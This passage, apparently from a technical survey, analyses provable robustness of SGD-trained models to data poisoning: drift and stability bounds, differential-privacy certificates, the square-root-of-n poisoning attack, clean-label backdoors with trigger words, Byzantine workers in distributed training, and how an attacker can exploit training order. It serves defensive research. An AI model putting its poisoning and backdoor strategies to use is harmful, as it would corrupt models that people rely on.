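This method works poorly when examples are sampled with replacement. Wu and colleagues require $\Delta$ to hold for every possible random order. A run with replacement could use the same example at every step, so only the trivial drift bound qualifies. The trainer could ignore rare draws and count their probability as part of $\delta$. One replaced example appears at most five times in 99.94% of runs, so $\Delta$ would be five times larger and $\delta$ about 0.0006. For ten poisoned examples, that $\delta$ alone adds a percentage point to the probability of a bad outcome.

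The noise can also certify individual predictions, although *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) describes differential privacy as guaranteeing a global metric such as accuracy. The privacy inequality covers any outcome, including "the model misclassifies this input". Suppose the defender draws many noise vectors and takes a vote among the resulting classifiers. For two classes, if the winning label gets more than $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}/2$ of the vote, the clean model with the same noise would have chosen it too. The threshold is 82% for $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The defender can apply this test to the poisoned model because the privacy inequality also holds with the two datasets exchanged.

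For a linear classifier, this vote is much weaker than the margin test. The noise is symmetric, so the vote always picks the label the model would give without noise. But in the example with 100 parameters, the vote needs a score of about 1.8 to reach 82%, while the margin test needs only 0.2 for ten poisoned examples. Noise is more useful for outcomes with no obvious margin, such as a high error rate among one group of users, or for models whose scores are not linear in the parameters.

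*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead trains with a version of SGD that clips each gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every step. It certifies single predictions on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 by comparing the vote shares of the two leading classes. The certificate covers added or removed training examples combined with a small change to the test input. Its central theorem starts from the unperturbed data, which a defender may not have, but the defender can start from the poisoned data because reversing the poisoning takes the same number of changes. The main drawback is that estimating the vote shares requires training many models. The paper also reports that an earlier certificate of this kind did not account for how sensitivity grows with the number of poisoned examples.

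In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) randomize the data instead of the updates. They train on random subsamples and add noise to features, labels and test inputs. Their certificates can account for how much an attacker changes each example, whereas a drift bound assumes the attacker can replace it entirely.

### Why about $\sqrt{n}$ examples can make an error almost certain

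Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a limit that no deterministic learner can escape. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from a distribution, and the learner misclassifies a particular input for a fraction $p_0$ of all possible training sets. An attacker who sees the whole training set can raise that fraction to at least $p_1$ by replacing no more than

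$$\sqrt{n \ln \frac{1}{p_0 (1 - p_1)}}$$

examples. For $n = 50{,}000$, raising the chance of an error from 1% to 99% takes at most 679 replacements, or 1.4% of the data. All the replacements have correct labels, so checking labels would not reveal the attack.

The theorem follows from a property of independent draws called concentration of measure. If you toss a fair coin 50,000 times, the number of heads has a standard deviation of about 112, so the chance of at least 25,260 heads is about 1%. But 99% of the time there are at least 24,740 heads, so turning 520 tails into heads is enough to reach 25,260. Something similar holds for any event, including "the model trained on these examples misclassifies this input". If the event has a probability of 1%, then 99% of training sets are within 679 changes of one where it occurs. This number is higher than 520 because the theorem covers every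 event, not only those that depend on a count.

The original proof shows only that such an attack exists. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that an attacker can find the replacements in polynomial time, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends this result to errors that are initially much rarer. A defender therefore can't rely on the attack being too hard to compute.

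### How the attack fits with the guarantees

The theorem may seem to contradict the margin test, especially when the test certifies more than $\sqrt{n}$ examples. For an input with norm 1 and a score of 1.5, the table compares the number of poisoned examples that the test certifies with the number that the attack requires. The weight-decay column uses $\gamma = 0.01$ and the average of all iterates.

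| Dataset size | Ten passes, $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 100$ | One pass, $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n}$, $B = 1$ | Weight decay | Attack, from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 74 | 167 | 374 | 679 |
| 5,000,000 | 74 | 1,677 | 37,499 | 6,786 |

With a step size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the certified number grows at the same rate as the attack budget and is about a quarter of it. With weight decay, the certified number grows in proportion to $n$, and for five million examples it is more than five times the attack budget.

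This is possible because the attack works only if the error already occurs for a sizeable share of training sets, and a large certified number of replacements rules that out. Suppose the learner classifies an input correctly with a score of at least 1.5 for more than 1% of training sets of five million examples. With weight decay, none of those predictions can be flipped with fewer than 37,500 replacements. But if the learner got the input wrong for 1% of training sets, then by the theorem an attacker could flip almost all of these predictions with 6,786 replacements. So the chance of an error before the attack must be less than 1%, and by the theorem's formula it is below $10^{-119}$. Limiting the effect of each example on the score also limits how much the score can vary from one random training set to another.

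For noisy models, it matters whether the errors come from the data or from the noise. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the model misclassifies an input 1% of the time. Replacing 679 examples can raise this rate to at most about 1.97%, since $e^{0.679} \approx 1.97$. The attack theorem does not apply directly to these errors because it assumes a deterministic learner. Mahloujifar and colleagues extend it to randomized learners only for bad events that depend on the training data, such as an error probability above one half.

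The 1% of errors must come mostly from the noise, which the attacker can't choose. If they came instead from 1% of training sets on which the noisy model always misclassifies the input, 99% of all training sets would be within 679 changes of one of those sets. By the privacy inequality, the model would then misclassify the input at least half of the time on almost every training set, which contradicts the overall error rate of 1%.

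The attacker in the $\sqrt{n}$ theorem must see the training set before deciding what to replace. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker who knows only the distribution of the data can be weaker than one who knows the actual examples. Their proof concerns the lasso, a regression method that selects relevant features. In some of their experiments, even knowing 20% of the dataset gave little advantage. Keeping the data secret may therefore stop some attacks that a drift bound can't exclude. Neither the drift bound nor differential privacy depends on this secrecy, and Deng and colleagues note that the guarantee from differential privacy holds even if the attacker chooses the entire training set.

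## Telling robustness to poisoning from good generalization on poisoned data

A drift bound and the margin test both compare a clean run with a poisoned one. Most research on the stability of SGD instead bounds the generalization gap, the difference between a model's test loss and its training loss. A small gap means only that the model does about as well on new data from the same source as on its training data. If that source is poisoned, the model may have a small gap and still behave as the attacker wants. Some of these papers include poisoned data, and readers can easily mistake their results for guarantees against poisoning.

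### Why stability limits the generalization gap

Suppose the training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are independent draws from one distribution. Draw another $n$ examples $z'_1, \dots, z'_n$ from it, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'_i$. The proof in Hardt and colleagues relies on a swap. The model $A(S)$ has never seen $z'_i$, so its expected test loss is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S); z'_i)]$. Its expected loss on the training example $z_i$ is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S); z_i)]$. Since $z_i$ and $z'_i$ have the same distribution, exchanging them leaves this expectation unchanged, so it equals $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S^{(i)}); z'_i)]$. Averaging over all $i$ gives

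$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z'_i) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z'_i)\big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{stab}}$$

Each term compares the losses of two models at the same test point, where the models' training sets differ in one example. Uniform stability bounds this difference in loss, so in the running example the expected gap after one pass is at most 0.2, or 0.004 with weight decay of 0.01.

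The swap works only because $z_i$ and $z'_i$ come from the same distribution, so both losses refer to the distribution the training data came from. If an attacker has altered that distribution, the theorem bounds the gap on altered data, not on clean data. If the attacker has instead picked $k$ particular examples, the training set no longer consists of independent draws from one distribution, and the theorem doesn't apply to it as a whole. Mahloujifar and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their work on generalization under attack with Bousquet and Elisseeff's work on generalization without an attack.

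### Poisoned models that generalize perfectly

Suppose an attacker flips every label in the running example, and training starts from $w = 0$. Every gradient then points the opposite way, so if the clean run ends at $w$, the poisoned run ends at $-w$. The loss of $-w$ on a flipped example equals the loss of $w$ on the original. The training loss, the test loss on fresh flipped data and the gap between them are therefore the same as they would be without the attack. But if the clean model classifies 95% of clean inputs correctly, the poisoned model misclassifies 95% of them.

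To see where the damage goes, let $w'$ be the poisoned model, $\hat R(w')$ its training loss, and $R_{\text{pois}}(w')$ and $R_{\text{clean}}(w')$ its expected losses on fresh poisoned and fresh clean examples. Then

$$R_{\text{clean}}(w') = \hat R(w') + \big[R_{\text{pois}}(w') - \hat R(w')\big] + \big[R_{\text{clean}}(w') - R_{\text{pois}}(w')\big]$$

Training lowers $\hat R(w')$, and stability limits the generalization gap $R_{\text{pois}}(w') - \hat R(w')$. Neither limits the difference between clean and poisoned test loss. With flipped labels, this difference equals the average of the clean model's margin $y\langle w, x\rangle$, because $\ln(1+e^m) - \ln(1+e^{-m}) = m$. It is larger when the model has learned the flipped labels more confidently.

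Flipping every label is easy to notice because accuracy on any trusted test set collapses, but a backdoor avoids this drop. In the text classifier with the made-up word, the 500 inserted examples change only that word's weight, to about 3.9, so the model's loss on clean texts is exactly what it would have been without them. Its loss on the inserted texts is about 0.02, and it would be the same on new texts from the attacker because they are identical. Testing on more data from either source would therefore not reveal the backdoor. But if the attacker adds the made-up word to a text of norm 1 with a score of $-3$, the score after rescaling is $(-3 + 3.9)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.64$, and the predicted label changes to $+1$.

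Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove that neural networks can behave in the same way. Their attacker adds a trigger to a fraction $a$ of the training examples in one class and leaves the labels alone. The expected error on clean data is then, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{4-2a}{1-a} \times (\text{error on the poisoned training set})$$

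plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a network of fixed size. If the attacker alters 10% of the class and the training error is 1%, the first part is 4.2%. Because altered examples break the assumption of independent draws, the proof selects a subset of the training set that still follows the clean distribution and applies a classical bound to that subset.

Yu and colleagues also bound how often the trigger fails on new inputs. This failure rate is at most of the order of the training loss divided by $a$, plus terms that are small if the trigger fools a network trained on clean data, looks similar on different inputs, and is easy to learn as a shortcut. With such a trigger, a low training loss on the poisoned data helps ensure both good accuracy on clean inputs and a working backdoor.

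### A bound that poisoning leaves unchanged

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, show directly that a stability bound on the generalization gap can be the same with and without poison. They study adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs each input within a small budget to make its loss as high as possible, and then updates the model on the result. The purpose is to make the model resist small changes to test inputs. For convex losses and a constant step size, an earlier uniform-stability bound on the gap is

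$$\left(\eta + \frac{2L}{n}\right)\alpha T L$$

The constant $\eta$ is proportional to the perturbation budget. It appears because two models with almost equal parameters may have different worst-case perturbations, and hence noticeably different gradients on the same example. With a budget of zero, the formula reduces to the convex bound of Hardt and colleagues.

In the poisoned version, the attacker applies a fixed rule to every example, so the training data are still independent draws from a single distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that the bound does not change, because an update on a poisoned example is an ordinary update on some other example, and the constants $L$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ already cover every possible example. Wang and colleagues point out that the bounds of Hardt and colleagues do not change either.

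The proof compares two runs on poisoned data that differ in one example. It never considers a run on clean data, so the result is not evidence that SGD resists poisoning. The bound of 0.2 in the running example is the same whether the labels are clean or an attacker has flipped them throughout, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Comparing the clean run with a fully poisoned one gives only the trivial bound of 10,000.

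Wang and colleagues also derive a bound that does depend on the distribution. It uses on-average stability, which draws the replacement example from the data distribution instead of taking the worst case. For ordinary training on a convex loss, with one pass and a constant step size, the bound is

$$\frac{2(1+\sqrt{2})\,\alpha L T \sigma}{n} + \frac{4L\sqrt{\alpha r T}}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the gradient over the distribution, and $r$ is the difference between the expected loss at the starting point and the lowest possible expected loss. In the running example, $r$ is at most 0.69, so the bound is about $0.48\sigma + 0.005$. It improves on the uniform bound of 0.2 if $\sigma$ is below about 0.4.

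This version helps explain how poison changes the gap, because an attack can alter both $\sigma$ and $r$. But the bound can be misleading, because it can fall even if the poison worsens predictions on clean data. For example, if a poison makes the training examples more alike and lowers $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.1, the bound falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show the same effect. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, and used poisons that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They poisoned the test images as well as the training images, to measure the gap on the poisoned distribution. The effective attacks narrowed it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they varied the strength of one attack and found that stronger poison led to a narrower gap and lower accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images.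 Anyone who used the gap as a measure of safety would have preferred the strongest poison. (Wang and colleagues call these poisons "stability attacks", but the name refers to the model's resistance to perturbed inputs, not to uniform stability.)

### Training with corrupt workers

Stability bounds are harder to interpret when the training procedure includes a defence. Boudou and colleagues analyse distributed training, in which a server combines gradients from $n$ workers, each holding $m$ examples. Up to $f$ workers are corrupt, where $f < n/2$, and the server doesn't know which ones. Poisoned workers follow the training procedure but use data the attacker fixed in advance. Byzantine workers can send the server anything, cooperate with each other, and react to honest workers' messages.

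The server's defence is a robust aggregation rule, which replaces the plain average of the gradients. Boudou and colleagues focus on smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of $n-f$ workers, the server computes the covariance matrix of their gradients. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix measures the spread in the direction in which the gradients vary most. The server then averages the gradients of the group whose largest eigenvalue is smallest. With 15 workers and $f = 5$, it has to compare 3,003 groups. If the ten honest workers send a gradient of 1 and the five corrupt ones send $-1$, SMEA selects the honest workers and returns 1, while the plain average would be 1/3.

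This selection can make training less stable, because a tiny change in an honest worker's data can change which group the server selects. Suppose three workers send gradients of $0$, $-1$ and $0.99$, and $f = 1$. SMEA averages the closest pair, $0$ and $0.99$, and gets $0.495$. If a change to one of the first worker's 100 examples moves that worker's gradient from $0$ to $-0.01$, the closest pair becomes $-0.01$ and $-1$, and the average is $-0.505$, so a change of $0.01$ in one gradient moves the update by $1$.

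For smooth convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove that the uniform stability of SGD with SMEA and poisoned workers is at most

$$2\alpha L^2 T\left(\frac{f}{n-f} + \frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right)$$

The second term is the usual bound for training on the $(n-f)m$ honest examples. The first comes from SMEA's selection of workers, and it doesn't shrink when each worker has more data. The proof compares the groups that SMEA selects in the two runs. These groups share at least $n-2f$ workers, and the updates from shared workers on unchanged data are non-expansive. At most $f$ workers in each group are missing from the other, and their bounded gradients can add up to $2\alpha L f/(n-f)$ to the distance between the runs at each step. A matching construction shows that the bound has the right order. Under strong convexity, the bound stops growing with $T$ but still includes a term of order $L^2 f/(\gamma(n-2f))$.

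The proof would give a smaller bound if SMEA preserved co-coercivity, the property that makes updates on shared examples non-expansive in ordinary SGD. Boudou and colleagues know of no robust aggregation rule that preserves it, and leave open whether one exists.

### Why arbitrary messages do more damage

With Byzantine workers and $f \ge n/3$, stability worsens by at least order

$$\alpha L^2 T\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

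For 101 workers of which 50 are corrupt, the square root is about 7.1, while $f/(n-f)$, the corresponding factor for poisoned workers, is 0.98.

A case with 15 workers, five of them Byzantine, and one example per worker shows how the proof works. The losses are linear, so gradients don't depend on the parameters. Five honest workers send $1$ and the other five send $-1$, which gives the honest group a variance of 1. The Byzantine workers all send $2$. A group of five $2$s and five $1$s has a variance of only 1/4, so SMEA selects it and returns 1.5, which is larger than any honest gradient.

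Now suppose one honest worker's gradient changes from $1$ to $0$, and the Byzantine workers respond by switching to an enormous value. SMEA rejects their values and averages the ten honest gradients, which gives $-0.1$. After five steps of size 1, the two runs are at $-7.5$ and $0.5$, which are 8 apart. The bound for poisoned workers in the same setting is 6.

The attack depends on reacting during training and sending gradients larger than $L$, and poisoned workers can do neither. With seven Byzantine workers out of 15, the same construction separates the runs by 12.2, which is more than the trivial bound of 10 for runs whose gradients are at most 1. Boudou and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the aggregated gradient. They also suggest that workers could use zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing their data, that they computed their gradients correctly from data they had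 committed to earlier. This would reduce Byzantine workers to poisoned ones, but it can't detect that the committed data are poisoned.

The square root appears because SMEA measures spread by variance. If $f$ corrupt gradients lie at distance $d$ from $n-2f$ identical honest ones, the variance of the group is $f(n-2f)d^2/(n-f)^2$. The corrupt workers can increase $d$ until this variance reaches the honest variance of $L^2$, which shifts the average by $fd/(n-f) = L\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. When $f < n/3, any group that includes all the corrupt workers must also include honest workers from both sides, so the corrupt workers have to send less extreme values. Boudou and colleagues' best proven lower bound for this range is within a constant factor of the rate for poisoning.

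Boudou and colleagues also ran their constructions numerically, using 15 workers with one example each, five steps, and $f$ from 1 to 7. Only one honest example was random, taking either of two values with equal probability, so the generalization gap is exactly the change in loss from replacing that example, divided by $4(n-f)$. With poisoned workers, the measured gap was close to the theoretical upper bound, which is 0.15 for $f = 5$. An attack with optimized Byzantine messages produced a clearly larger gap for every $f$. These experiments used data designed to be the worst case, so they confirm that the bounds are tight but don't show how large the effect would be in practice. The paper cites earlier experiments on realistic datasets in which Byzantine attacks also reduced test accuracy more than poisoning did.

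### Why the undefended rule looks more stable

All these results compare two runs that differ in one honest example, while the corrupt workers keep the same data or strategy. The factor $f/(n-f)$ therefore measures how much more sensitive training becomes to honest data, not how far the corrupt workers move the model.

Plain averaging can have a small stability bound without being robust to poisoning. Suppose 15 workers hold 1,000 examples each, five workers are poisoned, and the server takes five full-gradient steps of size 1 with $L = 1$. Replacing one honest example changes the plain average by at most $2/15{,}000$ per step, so the stability bound is about 0.0007. The bound for SMEA is 5. But if the five poisoned workers change their gradients from $1$ to $-1$, they shift the plain average by $2/3$ per step and move the model by 3.3 in total. When the ten honest workers all send $1$, the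 same attack has no effect on SMEA. Boudou and colleagues note that plain averaging remains just as stable when some workers are poisoned, but the loss on honest data may then be unbounded.

For plain averaging, we can bound the effect of poisoning by multiplying the limit for one example by the 5,000 examples the attacker controls, which gives 3.3 again. For SMEA, the limit for one replacement is half of the trivial bound, so the same method gives a vacuous bound after two replacements, even though SMEA may resist the attack completely.

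Boudou and colleagues obtain a guarantee against corrupt workers by combining the stability bound with a bound on how well the aggregation rule minimizes the honest workers' training loss. Together, the two bounds limit the expected loss on fresh honest data. This limit covers attacks that aim to do general damage, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because fresh honest data don't contain the trigger. Boudou and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work.

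## Applying the bound to non-convex losses

The convex drift bounds do not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Without convexity, a step on a clean example can widen the gap between the two runs, and the wider the gap already is, the more it can grow. A useful bound still holds if the trainer shrinks the step size quickly, but then the model barely trains. With a constant step size, one poisoned example can change the loss by its full range in the worst case, however large the dataset is.

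### How clean steps widen the gap

If the loss is $\beta$-smooth and the runs are a distance $\delta$ apart, their gradients on a shared example differ by at most $\beta\delta$. By the triangle inequality, one step leaves the runs at most

$$(1 + \alpha\beta)\,\delta$$

apart. On a convex loss the difference between the gradients pulls the runs together, which rules out this worst case. On a non-convex loss it can push them apart. Suppose the loss near $w = 0$ is $-5w^2$, a hilltop with $\beta = 10$. A step with $\alpha = 0.1$ turns $w$ into $2w$, so it doubles the distance between any two runs near the top. A hundred such steps would multiply the distance by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

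Bounded gradients cut this growth off. Each run moves by at most $\alpha L$ per step, so

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t + \alpha \min(\beta\delta_t,\, 2L)$$

at a shared step. The growth can be exponential until the distance reaches $2L/\beta$, which is 0.2 here with $L = 1$, and is at most linear after that. One use of a poisoned example can already separate the runs by 0.2. Every later clean step may then add another 0.2, which leads back to the trivial bound of 10,000 after one pass.

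Making the initial separation smaller barely helps. A separation of $10^{-8}$ can grow to 0.2 in 25 steps. If the trainer halves the poisoned gradient with tighter clipping or larger batches, the separation reaches 0.2 only one step later.

### The burn-in argument

Hardt and colleagues nevertheless obtained a bound that shrinks as the dataset grows. In a random order, the replaced example usually comes fairly late, and a decaying step size makes late steps small. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the step size never increases and is at most $c/t$ at step $t$. Choose a cutoff $t_0$ in the first pass, and call the steps up to it the burn-in period, as Hardt and colleagues do. With probability at most $t_0/n$, the run uses the replaced example during this period, and the proof then allows for the largest possible change in the loss, which is 1. Otherwise the two runs are still identical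 at step $t_0$.

After burn-in, each step has a chance of about $1/n$ of using the replaced example, so the expected distance satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le \Big(1 + \frac{\beta c}{t}\Big)\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2cL}{tn}$$

By the end of training, a separation that arises at step $t$ can grow by a factor of at most

$$\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\Big(1 + \frac{\beta c}{s}\Big) \le \Big(\frac{T}{t}\Big)^{\beta c}$$

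Because the steps shrink, this is a power of $T$ instead of an exponential. Adding up the separations from all steps after $t_0$, and multiplying by $L$ to convert distance into loss, gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stab}} \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2L^2}{\beta (n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}$$

A later cutoff makes it more likely that the run meets the replaced example during burn-in, but leaves less time for a separation to grow. Writing $q$ for $\beta c$, the best compromise is close to

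$$t_0 = \big(2cL^2\, T^{q}\big)^{1/(q+1)}$$

and substituting it gives the theorem:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stab}} \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{q}\Big)\frac{t_0}{n-1}$$

For $\beta c = 1$, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{T}/n$, so it shrinks as $n$ grows if the number of steps $T$ grows more slowly than $n^2$. Ten years later, *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) lists this theorem as the known result for smooth non-convex losses.

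### What the theorem gives for ten passes

The table applies the theorem to 50,000 examples, ten passes with one example per step, $L = 1$ and $c = 0.1$. For $k$ poisoned examples the bound is $k$ times as large, and it is vacuous once it reaches 1.

| Smoothness $\beta$ | Cutoff $t_0$ | Bound for one poisoned example | Poisoned examples that make it vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 0.013 | 80 |
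| 20 | 3,700 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 50 | 43,000 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 100 | 131,000 | 2.9 | 1 |

The step-size schedule that gives the seemingly useful bound of 0.013 is impractical. The step sizes add up to only about 1.4 over all ten passes, compared with 50,000 for a constant step size of 0.1. With $L = 1$, the parameters can therefore move at most about 1.4 from where they started. Almost half of that movement has to happen in the 316 burn-in steps, and by the end of the first pass the step size has fallen to 0.000002.

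Raising $c$ to compensate makes the bound uninformative. The trainer would need $c \approx 440$ to match the total step size of a single pass at $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\beta = 10$, the exponent $\beta c$ would be about 4,400, and the bound would be nearly 1 after one pass.

For $\beta = 100$, the cutoff in the formula lies beyond the end of the first pass. By then every shuffled run has used the poisoned example, so the burn-in argument does not work. With a cutoff inside the first pass, the smallest bound it gives is about 4,000. The figure of 2.9 is still valid, but only because a loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1.

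A cruder argument does better in this case. Until the run first uses the poisoned example, the drift is zero. From then on, the gradient bound limits it to $2L$ times the sum of the remaining step sizes. Averaged over a random position in the first pass, this is

$$2Lc\,(1 + \ln 10) \approx 0.66$$

whatever the value of $\beta$. The same argument stays below 1 for up to seven poisoned examples. But the result depends only on the number of passes, so it would be no better with five million examples than with 50,000. It beats the theorem here mainly because the model hardly moves.

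Standard regularization changes the bound little. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay of strength $\lambda$ replaces $\beta$ with $\beta - \lambda$, but a typical $\lambda$ of 0.0001 is negligible next to a $\beta$ of 100. Dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network to zero during training, lowers the effective $L$, but when $\beta c = 10$, halving $L$ lowers the bound only from 2.9 to 2.5.

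### Whether the theorem can be improved

Zhang and colleagues state a much smaller bound. For $E$ shuffled passes with step size $c/t$, where $E > 1$, their upper bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stab}} \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\,E^{\beta c}$$

With $\beta = 10$ and ten passes, this bound is 0.0004, about 30 times lower than the bound from Hardt and colleagues. The paper that derives this smaller bound also gives one for sampling with replacement, which is larger by a factor of $8 \ln n$. That bound is 0.035 here, so it does not improve on the one from Hardt and colleagues. The same paper constructs a problem for which the uniform stability is at least about $E^{\beta c}/(6n)$ when $\beta c$ is below 0.1. This is the same rate as the paper's upper bound, so the paper concludes that the rate is exact.

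The proof of the upper bound appears to count the chance of using the replaced example twice by mistake. It averages over the step at which the run first uses that example, and this average already accounts for that chance. But the proof also divides the separation at that step by $n$, as if the step had only a $1/n$ chance of using the example. The step is certain to use it, so the runs can separate by up to $2\alpha_t L$ there.

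An upside-down Huber loss shows how much this matters. Suppose every example the two datasets share has the loss $-5w^2$ for $|w| \le 0.1$, which continues as a straight line with slope $+1$ on the left and $-1$ on the right. The remaining example has the loss $w$ in one dataset and $-w$ in the other. Training starts at the maximum, $w = 0$, and both runs stay there until they reach the remaining example at some step $H$, which moves them to $-0.1/H$ and $0.1/H$ respectively. Each later step $t$ multiplies both positions by $1 + 1/t$ until they reach the linear parts of the loss.

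Averaged over $H$, the losses of the two final models at the test example with loss $w$ differ by about 0.01, which is more than 20 times the stated bound of 0.0004 and only slightly below the 0.013 from Hardt and colleagues. Flattening the losses further out to keep them between 0 and 1 barely changes the result. With $\beta = 5$, the difference is still more than ten times the stated bound.

For fixed $\beta$ and $c$, the difference in this example grows in proportion to $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$, the rate in the original theorem. So no proof that uses only $L$, $\beta$ and the range of the loss can improve that rate. *Select without Fear* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias, 2023) lists a lower bound on the generalization gap for such losses as an open problem. The example doesn't settle it, because the example uses a replacement chosen for maximum effect, whereas the generalization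 gap concerns random data.

### Exponential growth with constant steps

Deep learning practitioners rarely use a step size that decays like $1/t$ from the first step. For constant steps, Zhang and colleagues prove that the uniform stability can be as large as

$$\frac{e^{aT/2}}{n^2}$$

where $a$ is approximately $\alpha\beta$. For $a = 0.1$ and one pass over 50,000 examples, this is about $10^{1076}$.

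They reuse the quadratic problem from the convex case, but change the curvature from zero to $-\beta$ in the direction in which the replaced example separates the runs. The loss now falls away on both sides in that direction, so every later step multiplies the gap between the runs by $1 + \alpha\beta$.

This loss is smooth but has unbounded gradients, because its slope grows in proportion to the distance from the top. The loss also falls without limit. A change of $10^{1076}$ is therefore impossible for a model whose loss lies between 0 and 1. Clipping gradients also prevents such a change by restoring the trivial bound of 10,000 on the drift, and confining the parameters to a ball of radius $R$ prevents it by limiting the drift to $2R$.

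These limits remove the astronomical numbers but don't make training stable. In the upside-down Huber example, with losses flattened to stay between 0 and 1, a constant step size of 0.1 takes the runs from the top to opposite ends of the slope in about five steps. Unless the poisoned example comes within the last few steps of training, the test loss changes by almost its full range. The uniform stability is then close to 1 for every $n$, even though the loss is bounded and smooth with $L = 1$. The vacuous bound is therefore accurate in this setting, and proving a better one would require assuming some further property of the loss or the data.

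One could object that training has to start exactly at the top of a hill. If the start is random, clean examples will usually have sent both runs down the same side before the poison arrives. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized $\varepsilon$-Covers* (2022) contains an example that avoids this objection. It has a single parameter, confined to the interval from 0 to 4, and a starting point drawn uniformly from that interval. There are two kinds of example, with the losses

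$$\ell(w; 0) = \min\big\{(w-1)^2,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2\big\}, \qquad \ell(w; 1) = (w-1)^2$$

The loss for $z = 0$ has two valleys, at 1 and at 3, and the loss for $z = 1$ has only the valley at 1. Suppose the clean dataset consists entirely of zeros and the step size is 0.3. A clean run that starts above 2 settles at 3. If the attacker replaces one example with $z = 1$, a single step on it takes the run from 3 to 1.8, in the valley around 1, and no example of either kind pushes it back to the valley around 3. After enough steps, every poisoned run ends at 1, while half of the clean runs end at 3. The expected loss at $z = 1$ therefore differs by 2 between clean and poisoned training, however many clean examples there are.

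The loss for $z = 0$ is not smooth, because it has a kink at $w = 2$. But this case shows that one poisoned example can have a lasting effect without exponential growth, if it moves $w$ across a boundary and the clean data never move it back.

### How an attacker can shorten the burn-in period

With $\beta = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, a single poisoned example has a 0.6% chance of being sampled during the 316-step burn-in period. With 50 poisoned examples, the chance that at least one is sampled in that period is 27%, and with 500 it is 96%. The first of 500 poisoned examples appears after about 100 steps on average, when the step size is 20 times as large as it would be at the end of, for example, a 2,000-step burn-in period. Larger batches also make early sampling more likely, because each step uses more of the data. With batches of 100, a single poisoned example has a 63% chance of appearing within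 316 steps.

An attacker who controls the order of the examples can raise the bound without poisoning more of them. If the poisoned example comes first in each pass, there is no burn-in, so only the trivial drift bound remains, which is 2.7 for this schedule. If it comes last, the bound is about 0.00006. The most dangerous position here is the beginning, whereas with strong weight decay and a constant step size it was the end of training. If a trainer processes records in order of arrival, the attacker would want to submit one first.

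An example's position in the training order also poses a danger for convex losses when that order is fixed. Nikolakakis and colleagues consider a linear loss, the same order in every pass, and a step size that decays during each pass and then resets. The example in first position always gets the largest step, so the uniform stability is proportional to the number of passes and does not shrink as $n$ grows.

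They conclude that uniform stability is unsuitable for studying generalization under such schedules. Their alternative averages over the position of the replaced example. It gives a non-convex bound of order $T^{\beta c}/n$ for any sequence of examples chosen without looking at the data, when $c < 1/\beta$. This average can describe typical performance on new data, but it does not bound the effect of an attacker who can choose the position.

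Corrupt workers in distributed training also weaken the argument. Boudou and colleagues extend the burn-in theorem to robust aggregation with poisoned workers. Like their convex results, the extended theorem bounds the effect of replacing one honest example while the poison stays in place. With 15 workers, 1,000 examples per worker, $\beta = 10$, $L = 1$, a step size of $0.1/t$ and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.023 without corrupt workers and 2.0 with five. The runs with and without the replacement still agree until a worker uses the replaced example, but after that the server may select different workers in the two runs at every step.

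### Why full-batch gradient descent has no burn-in

In full-batch gradient descent, the poisoned example affects every step, including the first. Its weight is only $1/n$, but exponential growth in the separation quickly offsets this. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$, $L = 1$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the initial separation is at most $0.2/50{,}000 = 0.000004$. If it doubles at every step, it reaches 0.2 after 16 steps. A dataset 100 times larger would delay this by about seven steps.

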